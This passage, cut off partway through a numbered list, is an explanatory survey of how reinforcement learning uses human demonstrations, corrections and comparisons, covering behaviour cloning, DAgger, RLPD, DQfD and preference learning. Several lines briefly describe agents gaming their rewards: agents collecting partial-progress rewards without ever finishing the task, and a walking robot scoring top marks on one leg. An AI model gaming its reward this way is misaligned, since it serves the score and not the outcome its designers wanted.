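# Human feedback as a guide to exploration in reinforcement learning, and the problem of mixed-quality human data

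## How reinforcement learning explores and what human data adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, the environment returns a number (the reward), and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go, and engineers use it to teach robots to grasp, insert and stack things. Its weak point is the start of training, because an agent that begins with random behaviour has nothing to learn from until it happens to earn a reward. On a task with many steps, that can take impractically long.

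People can shorten the wait by performing the task for the agent to copy, taking the controls when the agent goes wrong, or judging which of its attempts was better. The resulting recordings vary in quality because they come from skilled people, unskilled people, and the agent's own poor early attempts. A learner that treats all the recordings alike can pick up bad habits along with good ones.

### States, rewards and values

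At each moment the environment is in some state, s. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, the state might be the positions of the blocks and the gripper, and an action, a, might be a small movement of the gripper. After each action, the agent receives a reward, r, and the environment enters a new state, s'. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

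The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of all future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with γ set to 0.98. At that setting, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 36% of its full value, and a reward 250 steps away, the time they allowed for a tower of six blocks, counts for less than 1%.

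Most algorithms in this field estimate a Q-value, written Q(s,a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage is Q(s,a) minus the policy's average value in that state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the relative gain from one action over the average action there.

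The algorithm can learn Q-values without waiting for the end of every episode by using the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next. It takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s') and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards the target r + γQ(s',a'), where a' is the action the policy would choose in the new state. This target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for the final correct move and 0 for every earlier move, and γ is 0.9. After a success, repeated updates give the last move a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start. If all estimates start at zero, every target before the first success is 0 + γ × 0, so the updates change nothing.

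When actions are continuous, like the angle of a joint, the algorithm cannot check every possible action to find the best one. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to output actions with high estimated Q-values.

### Why random exploration fails

A sparse reward arrives only when the agent completes the task. Robot builders often prefer sparse rewards because completion is easy to check, for example by testing whether a block is on its target. Sparse rewards also avoid a problem with hand-made rewards for partial progress, which can lead an agent to collect those rewards without ever finishing the task.

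In a task of 20 binary choices where only one sequence is right and the reward comes only at the end, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 episodes. At five seconds an episode, that many episodes take about two months of continuous operation, and the agent still has a 37% chance of never having succeeded. Each failure rules out only one sequence. A single successful demonstration shows the right choice at all 20 steps and gives the Bellman updates a reward to propagate back to earlier steps.

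Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, use a similar example, a boat that must steer right N times in a row to reach a chest. Random steering gets there with probability (1/2)^N, and the expected number of episodes is 2^N. They also show that the exponential cost belongs to the way of exploring and isn't always in the task itself. The boat's position is visible after every move, so an agent can learn which action means "right" in each cell. If it also assumes, until it finds out otherwise, that the chest holds treasure, it learns the best policy within N episodes. (That escape depends on informative intermediate states. If the 20 choices give no sign of progress at all, the best an agent can do is avoid repeating itself, which still leaves about half a million episodes on average.)

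Osband and colleagues note that optimistic exploration methods work reasonably well when there are few enough states to enumerate, but that scaling them up was still an open challenge. The usual practice was to add random noise to the currently preferred action, which takes on the order of 2^N episodes in their example.

The block-stacking experiment shows the same thing in a less artificial setting. Nair and colleagues rewarded their simulated arm only when all the blocks were in place. Reinforcement learning alone stacked three blocks 0% of the time, because random movements almost never grasp a block. Copying 100 human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, reached 1%. Reinforcement learning that also trained on the demonstrations reached 99%. These figures are medians, over five runs, of each run's best success rate, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance differences between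 runs. The researchers also tried a simpler combination, first training the actor to copy people and then switching to ordinary reinforcement learning, but it reached only 1%. The critic was still untrained at the switch, so its ratings were meaningless, and within the first round of training they erased what the actor had learned.

### What people can supply

Human input comes in three main forms: demonstrations, interventions, and comparisons or ratings.

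A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the whole task. It contains the person's action in every state on the path they took and, if they succeed, proof that the path leads to the reward. It doesn't cover states off that path or show how bad the alternatives were. It also requires someone who can do the task. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that some robots are awkward for people to operate and that skilled operators are scarce for some tasks.

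An intervention, or correction, is when a person takes control during the agent's own attempt. It gives the learner example actions for a state the agent reached on its own, and it suggests that the person disliked what the agent was doing just before. In the 20-choice task, if a person makes ten of the choices, the agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the other ten correctly.

When people give comparisons or ratings, they judge what the agent did instead of showing it what to do. This requires less skill, since judging is often easier than doing. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites deep TAMER, a system in which people rated an agent's actions as it played and the agent ended up better at the task than its trainers. For comparisons, a person typically watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better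 one. The algorithm then fits a reward function under which the preferred clips score higher, and trains the agent on it. In the 20-choice task, a person who can see which of two failed attempts went further before its first error could reveal the whole sequence in 20 comparisons, by judging pairs that differ in one choice at a time. The comparisons reveal nothing if the person can see only that both attempts failed.

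A trainer's ratings can depend on the agent's current skill, which matters for data quality. A trainer may praise a mediocre move from a beginner and ignore the same move a week later. The rating then measures how much the action improves on the agent's current policy (roughly, the action's advantage) rather than how good the action is in itself. Zhang and colleagues report tests with synthetic feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the algorithm interpreted the ratings in line with how they were produced.

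### Copying people, and how errors compound

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the action the person took in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no exploration.

Small errors can compound in behavioral cloning. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it may make on the order of T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than Tε, because one mistake can carry the agent into a state that no demonstration covers, and every remaining step may then go wrong too. The T²ε total comes from multiplying the ε chance of such a mistake at each step by the number of steps that remain, then summing over all steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this as a bound on how much worse the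 cloned policy can perform than the expert, and note that some problems reach it. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes could rise from 0.5 to as many as 25.

They also show that more of the same data may not help. In a kart-racing game, they trained a steering policy on a person's laps, and the kart kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the player trained to imitate it kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so no recording showed what to do when standing right against an obstacle.

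Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects expert actions in the states the learner visits. It begins with a policy cloned from demonstrations. The learner runs that policy, the expert labels each visited state with the action they would have taken, and the algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on everything, and repeats the cycle. In the kart game, with about 1,000 labels per round, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The bound on how far the policy can fall short of the expert improves to roughly uTε, where u is the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over right after it. If an expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound no longer grows with the square of T, but if one slip is fatal, u can be as large as T and DAgger gains nothing in the worst case.

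Later theory has produced both lower and higher figures than T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. The analysis assumes that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy and that the same network is used at every time step. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall then grows only linearly with task length when every step can earn reward, and doesn't grow at all when the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as with a single reward for success. Under these conditions, querying the expert online, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement without further assumptions about the policies.

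Imitation can fail more badly on robots, because their actions are often continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from its data. Each system's expert stabilises it but would destabilise the other, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well must go wrong in one of them. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that choose among actions in a more complicated random way, can avoid this growth, and so can plain cloning if the expert's data is spread widely enough. The proof is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result, which relies on matching the expert exactly most of the time. A learner can do that when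 the actions are game buttons but not when they are joint angles. Exponential growth is also a worst case, and Foster and colleagues found no growth with task length in their own test on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions.

Two details of the Foster analysis matter more for mixed data than the growth rates. First, the "expert" can be any policy, good or bad, so the analysis guarantees only that the copy comes close to whoever supplied the recordings. Second, the dependence on T² returns in general when the expert acts randomly, and data pooled from several people looks to the learner much like data from one person acting randomly.

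DAgger has a further problem when the expert is human. It asks a person to give the right steering angle while the learned policy drives the car, or while control switches at random between the policy and the person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people steer by feeling the car respond. If their input has no effect, or only sometimes has one, they perceive a lag and overcorrect, which makes the labels worse. On this account, DAgger improves the data's coverage of states but lowers the quality of the actions recorded there.

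HG-DAgger (for "human-gated") lets the person decide when to take control. The learner drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe situation. The person then takes the wheel, brings the car back to safety and hands back control. The algorithm records actions only during these stretches of uninterrupted human control. Kelly and colleagues tested it on weaving between parked cars. Each method started from the same policy, cloned on 10,000 human labels, and added up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that worse labels were the cause, though they did not measure label quality directly. On a real car among simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times, DAgger's once and HG-DAgger's never.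 These counts are very small, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a hint. The method needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some tasks.

HG-DAgger still only copies the human. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a later shift towards using human corrections in reinforcement learning while the agent trains, so that it can keep improving beyond the level of the corrections. This is usually called human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning.

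### A buffer of many behaviours

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they reuse for training, because learning from each transition only once would waste most of the agent's experience. Earlier versions of the policy chose the actions in the buffer, so using it requires off-policy learning (*Reinforcement learning*, 2024), which means learning from data that a different policy produced. An algorithm that can do this can also learn from human data. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) put demonstrations and the agent's own attempts into one buffer.

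The behaviour policy for a piece of data is the policy that produced it, and a typical buffer holds data from many. Several people may have contributed, each with their own technique. One person's performance also varies from day to day, and their behaviour may be inconsistent even within a session. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people act partly on memory, so the same expert may act differently when they meet the same state twice. The buffer also holds data from successive versions of the agent, from random to competent.

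If β₁, β₂ and so on are these behaviour policies, the probability that an action recorded in state s is a is a weighted average, β(a|s) = w₁(s)β₁(a|s) + w₂(s)β₂(a|s) + …, where each weight is that source's share of the buffer's visits to s. The weights depend on the state. A skilled operator seldom drops a block, so most of the buffer's data on the moments after a drop may come from the least skilled contributors, even if they supplied a small part of the data overall.

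Some evidence suggests that learning from stale behaviour hurts performance even when no people are involved. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied the age of the oldest policy in the buffer across 14 Atari games. With a buffer of one million transitions, making the oldest policy ten times older than in the standard set-up cut median performance by about 57%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of old data, because stretching a fixed-size buffer over a longer period also means that the agent gathers fewer new transitions per update.

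### How poor data reaches the policy

Poor data can enter the learned policy in two places: the actions that the policy copies, and the value estimates that it trusts.

Copying is the more obvious route, because any training term that rewards the policy for matching recorded actions pulls it towards the mixture of behaviour in the buffer. If most of the recordings are poor, the policy will be pulled mostly towards poor behaviour. Even good recordings can combine badly. If half the drivers pass a parked car on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimises its average squared distance from their steering will average the two directions and steer towards the car.

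A less visible problem is value overestimation, in which the critic rates actions higher than their true future reward. This can happen even when the critic's errors are unbiased. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimate for each is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The expected error is zero, but an agent that picks the highest-rated action will almost always pick one rated +1, and the Bellman target then passes that false value back to earlier states. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that actor-critic methods have this problem too. It describes a loop in which the critic rates a bad action highly, the actor learns to take it, and the next round of targets builds on the mistake.

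An agent that keeps acting can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a lower reward than expected, and lowering its estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can't make this check. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, using a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data, which only one of them generated. The other agent did much worse in every trial. They then trained an agent only on a million transitions from a trained expert, and it failed to learn at all. The expert's data contained no bad actions, so it couldn't correct the critic's estimates of them. The agent drifted towards actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

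A critic trained only on excellent recordings can still be badly wrong, because its training data contains no examples of failure. This complicates any plan to clean a dataset by deleting its worst recordings. Recordings of mixed quality cause a different distortion, in which the critic credits a mistake for a success that happened only because someone corrected the mistake.

### Two costs

Researchers call a method sample-efficient if it needs little data, but the agent's experience and human time can each be scarce. Gathering experience requires the agent to take steps, which on a robot takes hours of operation and causes wear.

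In the block-stacking work, learning to pick up a block and place it took 100 demonstrations and about a million time steps, equivalent to some six hours on a real robot. For the towers, the researchers also discarded more than half of the demonstrations they recorded, usually because the tower fell as they let go of a block, and the figure of 100 doesn't include that effort. Stacking the taller towers took so much experience that Nair and colleagues call it impractical outside simulation.

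Methods that need less human effort can need more experience from the agent, and vice versa. Comparisons take little human effort, covering as little as 1% of the agent's actions in work that Zhang and colleagues (2019) cite, but the agent must still generate all the behaviour that people judge. Corrections can save the agent a lot of unproductive exploration, but a person has to be present to give them. Label counts don't measure the time that person spends supervising. HG-DAgger stores an action only while the person is driving, so the label count falls as the policy improves and the person drives less, but someone still has to watch the whole run, ready to take over.

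## Demonstrations in the replay buffer: RLPD

The simplest way to use demonstrations in off-policy learning is to put them in the replay buffer with the agent's steps. The hard part is deciding how often to sample them, since a few thousand human steps would rarely be drawn at random from among hundreds of thousands of the agent's. DQfD and DDPGfD, two algorithms DeepMind published in 2017, set the proportion based on the learner's errors. RLPD, from 2023, always takes half of each training batch from the demonstrations, and many robot-learning systems still do the same.

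### DQfD and DDPGfD

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) trained agents on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Their algorithm, DQfD, trains on these recordings alone for 750,000 updates before it starts to play. It then adds its own transitions to the buffer and overwrites the oldest ones when the buffer is full, but it never deletes a demonstration.

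DQfD draws its batches by prioritised replay, which picks a transition more often if the critic's last estimate for it was far from the Bellman target. It also adds a small constant to each transition's priority, 0.001 for the agent's steps and 1 for demonstrated ones. With DQfD's other settings, a demonstrated step is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as an agent's step when the critic has no error on either. The share of demonstrations in the batches can change during training. In most games it levelled off, but in very hard exploration games such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge it kept rising, perhaps because the demonstrations became more useful as the agent reached new screens.

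The other main component is a margin loss. DQfD has no separate actor and simply plays the action with the highest Q-value. For a state s where the person chose action a_E, the margin loss is

max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E),

where l is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss falls to zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value is at least 0.8 above all the others. Hester and colleagues added it to prevent overestimation of the many actions that the demonstrations leave untried. Without it, the Bellman updates would spread whichever arbitrary value happened to be largest.

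DQfD also uses 10-step returns, which add up ten recorded rewards before adding an estimate of later ones, so a reward affects the value estimates of earlier states after fewer updates. It penalizes large network weights to limit overfitting to the small set of demonstrations.

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a strong learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually outscored the best human recording in 14 games. The researchers removed components of DQfD on two games, and without the margin loss the agent started much lower and improved more slowly. They also tried two methods without a margin loss, one that filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start and one that mixed demonstrations into every batch. Both did worse than DQfD, and the researchers concluded that a supervised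 loss was critical.

The drawback of using a margin loss on recordings of mixed quality is that it ranks the person's action first even when the action is bad. The Bellman updates may lower a bad action's value, but the margin loss keeps pushing it back up throughout training.

DDPGfD, from Vecerik and colleagues, adapts the approach to robot arms, whose actions are continuous, and has no imitation loss. It keeps the demonstrations in the buffer permanently, gives them extra sampling priority, and makes 40 updates per environment step. It also scales down the loss on transitions that it draws unusually often. This fully corrects for the uneven sampling, so demonstrations are drawn more often but on average carry no more weight in training than their share of the buffer.

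The arm learned four simulated insertion tasks from 100 demonstrations each. The demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. The arm usually needed only a quarter to half as many steps as its demonstrators. One demonstration was enough for it to learn to insert a plastic clip, although more sped up learning. The demonstrations for fitting a hard drive into a computer case were relatively poor, but DDPGfD still beat the same algorithm without demonstrations, even when that algorithm had a hand-tuned reward for partial progress.

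### How RLPD works

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether an ordinary off-policy algorithm could use earlier data without any pretraining or imitation loss. Their algorithm, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), modifies soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly. It keeps two buffers. One holds the prior data, which can be human demonstrations or recordings of any other policy, and the other starts empty and collects the agent's own steps. Each batch of 256 transitions takes 128 from each buffer, which Ball and colleagues call symmetric sampling. Both halves go through the same losses, and nothing in the actor's loss favours the recorded actions. (Later methods put such a term back, with some care about when it applies.)

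The prior data can influence the policy only through the critic, so a demonstration is of little use until Bellman updates have carried its reward back to earlier states. RLPD therefore makes 20 updates for every step the agent takes. So many updates on so little data can cause overfitting. To limit this, RLPD trains an ensemble of ten critics that start from different random weights. For each batch, it picks two critics at random and builds the targets from the lower of their estimates, while the actor trains on the average of all ten. This reduces the effect of an overestimate that only one critic makes. In the tests, the ensemble controlled overfitting better than penalising large weights. Randomly switching off parts of the network worked on a walking task but not on harder tasks with sparse rewards.

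Some settings still depended on the task. When a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a large maze, taking the lower of two critics' estimates was too pessimistic, and using one randomly chosen critic worked better.

### How layer normalisation limits overestimation

With symmetric sampling alone, the critic sometimes overestimated untried actions, and its values grew without limit. The usual kind of network is made of straight-line pieces, so outside its data it continues along the slope it had at the edge. Suppose a critic's estimates rise from 0.4 to 0.5 as a gripper's speed rises from 4 to 5 cm per second. At 50 cm per second, the same line gives 5, even if the highest possible return is 1. The actor then learns to prefer the overestimated actions, and the critic uses their values to train its own estimates, which compounds the error.

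Layer normalisation is a step inside the network that rescales the hidden activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next). It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so that the vector of activations, ψ(s,a), has the same length c for every input. The critic then sets negative entries to zero, an operation called relu, and multiplies the result by its final weights w. Zeroing entries can't lengthen a vector, and the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

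|Q(s,a)| = |wᵀ relu(ψ(s,a))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖relu(ψ(s,a))‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ(s,a)‖ = c‖w‖.

An extreme action can change the direction of ψ but not its length, so it can't produce an arbitrarily extreme value. Ball and colleagues illustrated this by training small networks on points in a circle, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's predictions kept growing, while the normalised network's stayed bounded.

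Even with the bound, an untried action can get too high a value, and the bound loosens if training increases w. RLPD can tolerate moderate errors because the agent keeps acting and can correct them. The policy can also explore actions that are missing from the data, because the algorithm doesn't hold it close to the recordings. But RLPD depends on fresh experience, and it did not work when every batch came entirely from prior data.

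### Experiments with a simulated hand

The test closest to human teaching used Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball to a target. The reward is sparse, and the score is the percentage of time steps in which the task is complete, so faster solutions score higher. The prior data mixed a few human demonstrations with many attempts by a policy trained to imitate them. On the door task, RLPD scored 2.5 times the best earlier result.

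Ball and colleagues also tried keeping only the human demonstrations, 22 of the original 500 trajectories. RLPD still did better than earlier work, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. With the full dataset, removing layer normalisation had mostly made results vary more between runs, and the average on the ball task was slightly better without it. This fits the explanation above, since 22 similar demonstrations leave far more untried actions for the critic to extrapolate to.

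### Symmetric sampling against filling the buffer

Suppose people have recorded 20 demonstrations of 50 steps, 1,000 transitions in all, and each demonstration ends in a reward. The agent has added 99,000 transitions of its own without ever succeeding. If the algorithm samples uniformly from a single buffer, demonstrations make up 1% of the data it draws, or two or three transitions in a batch of 256, and only about one batch in 20 contains a reward. Symmetric sampling draws half of each batch, 128 transitions, from the demonstrations, so more than nine batches in ten contain a reward. The demonstrations' share stays at 50% as the agent's buffer grows, whereas under uniform sampling it would fall to 0.1% by the time the buffer held a million transitions.

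As the example would suggest, symmetric sampling led to clearly better exploration in the pen task, where the only prior data were human demonstrations, than putting the demonstrations into a single buffer at the start. In the door task, the single buffer worked just as well for exploration, but its results varied more from run to run.

A large prior dataset causes the opposite problem. If the buffer starts with a million old transitions, the agent draws only 9% of its training data from its own experience after 100,000 steps. Ball and colleagues tested this situation on simulated walking robots with abundant recordings of medium quality. Starting with these recordings in the buffer gave the agent an early lead over an agent without prior data, but its progress later stalled, probably because it trained too little on the results of its current behaviour. With symmetric sampling, the agent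 also learned faster at first, and it eventually matched the final performance of the agent without prior data.

### When the prior data is poor

Suppose the 1,000 demonstration transitions all come from clumsy, failed attempts. Half of every batch then contains no reward and covers states that a good policy would avoid. Once the agent has taken 99,000 steps, its own experience makes up 50% of each batch instead of 99%, and each demonstrated step is sampled 99 times as often as one of the agent's. With 20 updates per step, training will by then have used each demonstrated step about 250,000 times.

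RLPD's critic can learn from the clumsy actions that they don't work, whereas an imitation loss would copy them. The clumsy actions still do harm, but less directly. A network of limited size fits best where its data is densest, so the critic becomes more accurate about the demonstrators' mistakes and less accurate about the situations the agent now faces. Symmetric sampling also doesn't distinguish between good and bad recordings, so if half the demonstrations are poor, a quarter of every batch is poor.

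In the original tests, RLPD was not very sensitive to the proportion of prior data in each batch. Using 25% slightly improved the final result for a walking robot with medium-quality recordings, but it slowed learning and made results more variable on sparse-reward tasks. Ball and colleagues judged 50% to be the best compromise.

More recent work suggests that compromise is less general. *ROAD* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple learner to cross a short row of states in as few moves as possible. The learner improved faster with 10% prior data than with 50% when the prior data came from a poor policy, but 50% was better when half the data came from the best policy. *ROAD* also varied the proportion in RLPD, using simulated walking robots and three grades of prior data, and found that no fixed proportion was consistently best.

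Their remedy, ROAD, tries different proportions during training and favours those that seem to be working. It can't measure the policy's true performance at every moment, so it uses the critic's estimates. A proportion scores higher if the critic rates the policy's actions above the recorded ones in states from the prior data. It scores lower if the critic does the same in the agent's own recent states, which early in training is a sign of overestimation. With RLPD, ROAD matched or beat the best fixed proportion, though all the tests were in simulation.

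But the best proportion depends on more than data quality. Yang and colleagues also tested an algorithm that trains on the prior data before it starts to act. With expert recordings of a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, 50% was the best fixed proportion they tried. With expert recordings of a two-legged walker, the algorithm scored 90 at 10% and 58 at 50%. They ran each setting four times and some results varied widely, so the individual scores are rough.

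Poor prior data also does little damage on some tasks. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RLPD scored 91.5 on HalfCheetah with prior data from random behaviour and 95.5 with data from a medium-quality policy. The gap was larger on the walker task, where it scored 87.7 with random data and 121.6 with medium-quality data. But both tasks give a reward at every step, and Ball and colleagues note that agents learn such tasks fairly quickly without any prior data, so these scores are weak evidence about sparse-reward tasks.

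### RLPD on real robots

RLPD became widely used in robotics partly through *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a free software package. SERL adds what the algorithm needs to run on a physical arm: an image classifier that detects whether an attempt succeeded, a second policy that can learn to put the objects back for the next attempt, and a controller that limits the force of contact.

Starting from 20 demonstrations per task, SERL took 20 minutes to learn to insert a component into a circuit board and 31 minutes to learn to route a cable. It took 105 minutes in total to train two policies, one to move an object between bins and one to move it back. SERL then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. Policies cloned from 100 expert demonstrations succeeded roughly 10 times in 100 at insertion, 20 at cable routing and 59 at moving the object. Researchers at another university used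 SERL on a peg-insertion task and succeeded in all 100 trials after 19 minutes of training.

Current systems use RLPD in much the same way. In *USER*, Zang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with RLPD on four tasks, using 20 to 40 demonstrations per task, and success rates approached 100%. On peg insertion, soft actor-critic did about as well without demonstrations, but it had a hand-designed reward for partial progress, while RLPD had only a sparse reward. The hand-designed reward worked less well on plugging in a charger, which requires more precision.

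RLPD has also become a standard baseline. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) compares its method with RLPD at the original settings of ten critics, 20 updates per step and batches split evenly between prior and online data.

According to *SymmGrid* (2026), the basic version needs consistent lighting because it doesn't vary the brightness of its training images. It also struggles when the current observation leaves out something important. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a version without memory succeeded in 0.6% of episodes, while two versions whose networks kept information from earlier moments succeeded in 64% and 79%.

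The content of the prior half has changed most. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), the batches are still half prior data and half new experience, but the training data includes people's live corrections as well as demonstrations. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) applies the half-and-half rule to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. Its demonstration buffer holds corrections and the 20 fastest successful attempts so far, so the data in that half of the batch can improve during training, whereas the original RLPD's prior buffer stays fixed.

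*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) draws a smaller share, 20% of each batch, from a separate buffer of successful episodes to keep failures from dominating early training, when only 2–5% of attempts succeed. Both designs select by outcome, so they exclude the agent's failed attempts but keep any clumsy moves within a successful episode.

Some researchers propose dropping the prior data once the agent starts practising. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) first trains a policy and critic on the recordings, then lets the policy act for a short warm-up period to gather data that helps correct the critic. After that, training continues on new experience alone. The paper reports faster learning and better final performance than methods that keep the old data. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have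 questioned how well this generalises to other environments.

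## Human comparisons that choose where to explore: HuGE

RLPD needs prior data, which usually has to come from someone who can perform the task. Comparing attempts takes less skill, but if the agent maximises a reward fitted to the comparisons, people's mistakes distort the goal it pursues. HuGE, a method from 2023, uses the comparisons only to decide where the agent explores next.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

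Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method that most later work builds on. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every step of the two clips that a person compares, and R₁ and R₂ are the clips' totals. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, then predicts how likely the person is to prefer clip 1:

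P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ is 1 higher than R₂, the predicted probability is 73%, and if it is 5 higher, 99.3%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −ln P over the choices people made. Meanwhile the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. (PACT, a later method, infers preferences from human interventions instead.)

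Under the plain formula, one wrong answer about an obvious pair can distort the reward greatly. When the gap is 5, choosing the worse clip adds 5.0 to the loss, while choosing the better one adds less than 0.01. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. No answer then has a predicted probability below 5%, so no single comparison can add more than 3.0 to the loss.

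Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Comparisons can mislead even when every answer is correct. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used error-free simulated answers but gathered them all at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the task, because it was trained only on early behaviour. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless, repetitive volleys.

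### PEBBLE

Their agents learned only from fresh experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, combined comparisons with a replay buffer and off-policy learning. Each stored transition carries the reward that the reward model predicted at the time, so the critic would end up training on rewards from several versions of the model at once. To prevent this, PEBBLE recomputes every reward in the buffer whenever the reward model changes.

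PEBBLE also begins with an exploration phase that uses no human feedback. A person has little basis for choosing between two clips of a robot twitching on the floor, so the agent first practises reaching unfamiliar states. Its reward for a state is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest state in the buffer, which is high when the agent has seen few similar states. People begin comparing clips after 10,000 steps of this exploration.

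PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks, using 1,400 comparisons from an error-free simulated teacher. A version of the 2017 method with up to 2,100 comparisons fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers also gave comparisons themselves, using 50 to teach the backflip and 200 to make a two-legged robot walk on both legs. An agent trained on the standard reward had earned top scores by using only one leg.

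### How wrong answers change what the agent learns

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested these methods with simulated teachers with human failings. PEBBLE and the 2017 method did fairly well when the teacher skipped uninformative pairs or called close ones equal. They often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, even if only 10% of the time.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RIME* that wrong answers bias the reward model, which biases the critic trained on its rewards, and then the actor trained on the critic's estimates. This can undo what the agent gained in the exploration phase. More experience can correct an ordinary overestimate, but it doesn't fix this error because the faulty model also supplies the reward for that experience.

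RIME filters the answers by ignoring a comparison if the reward model assigns the recorded answer a very low probability, and reversing it if the probability is even lower. This relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Filtering with a bad reward model would remove correct answers, so RIME first trains the model to predict the exploration rewards and starts with a looser filter. RIME clearly outperformed earlier methods in tests with simulated errors.

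### How HuGE works

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward function does two jobs: it defines success, and it steers exploration. HuGE (Human Guided Exploration) uses human answers only for steering. It is for tasks where success means reaching a particular state, such as three blocks stacked in the right order. Its policy takes a goal as an extra input, so the same network can try to reach any state. Training repeats five steps:

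1. A person sees two states that the agent has visited and says which is nearer the goal.
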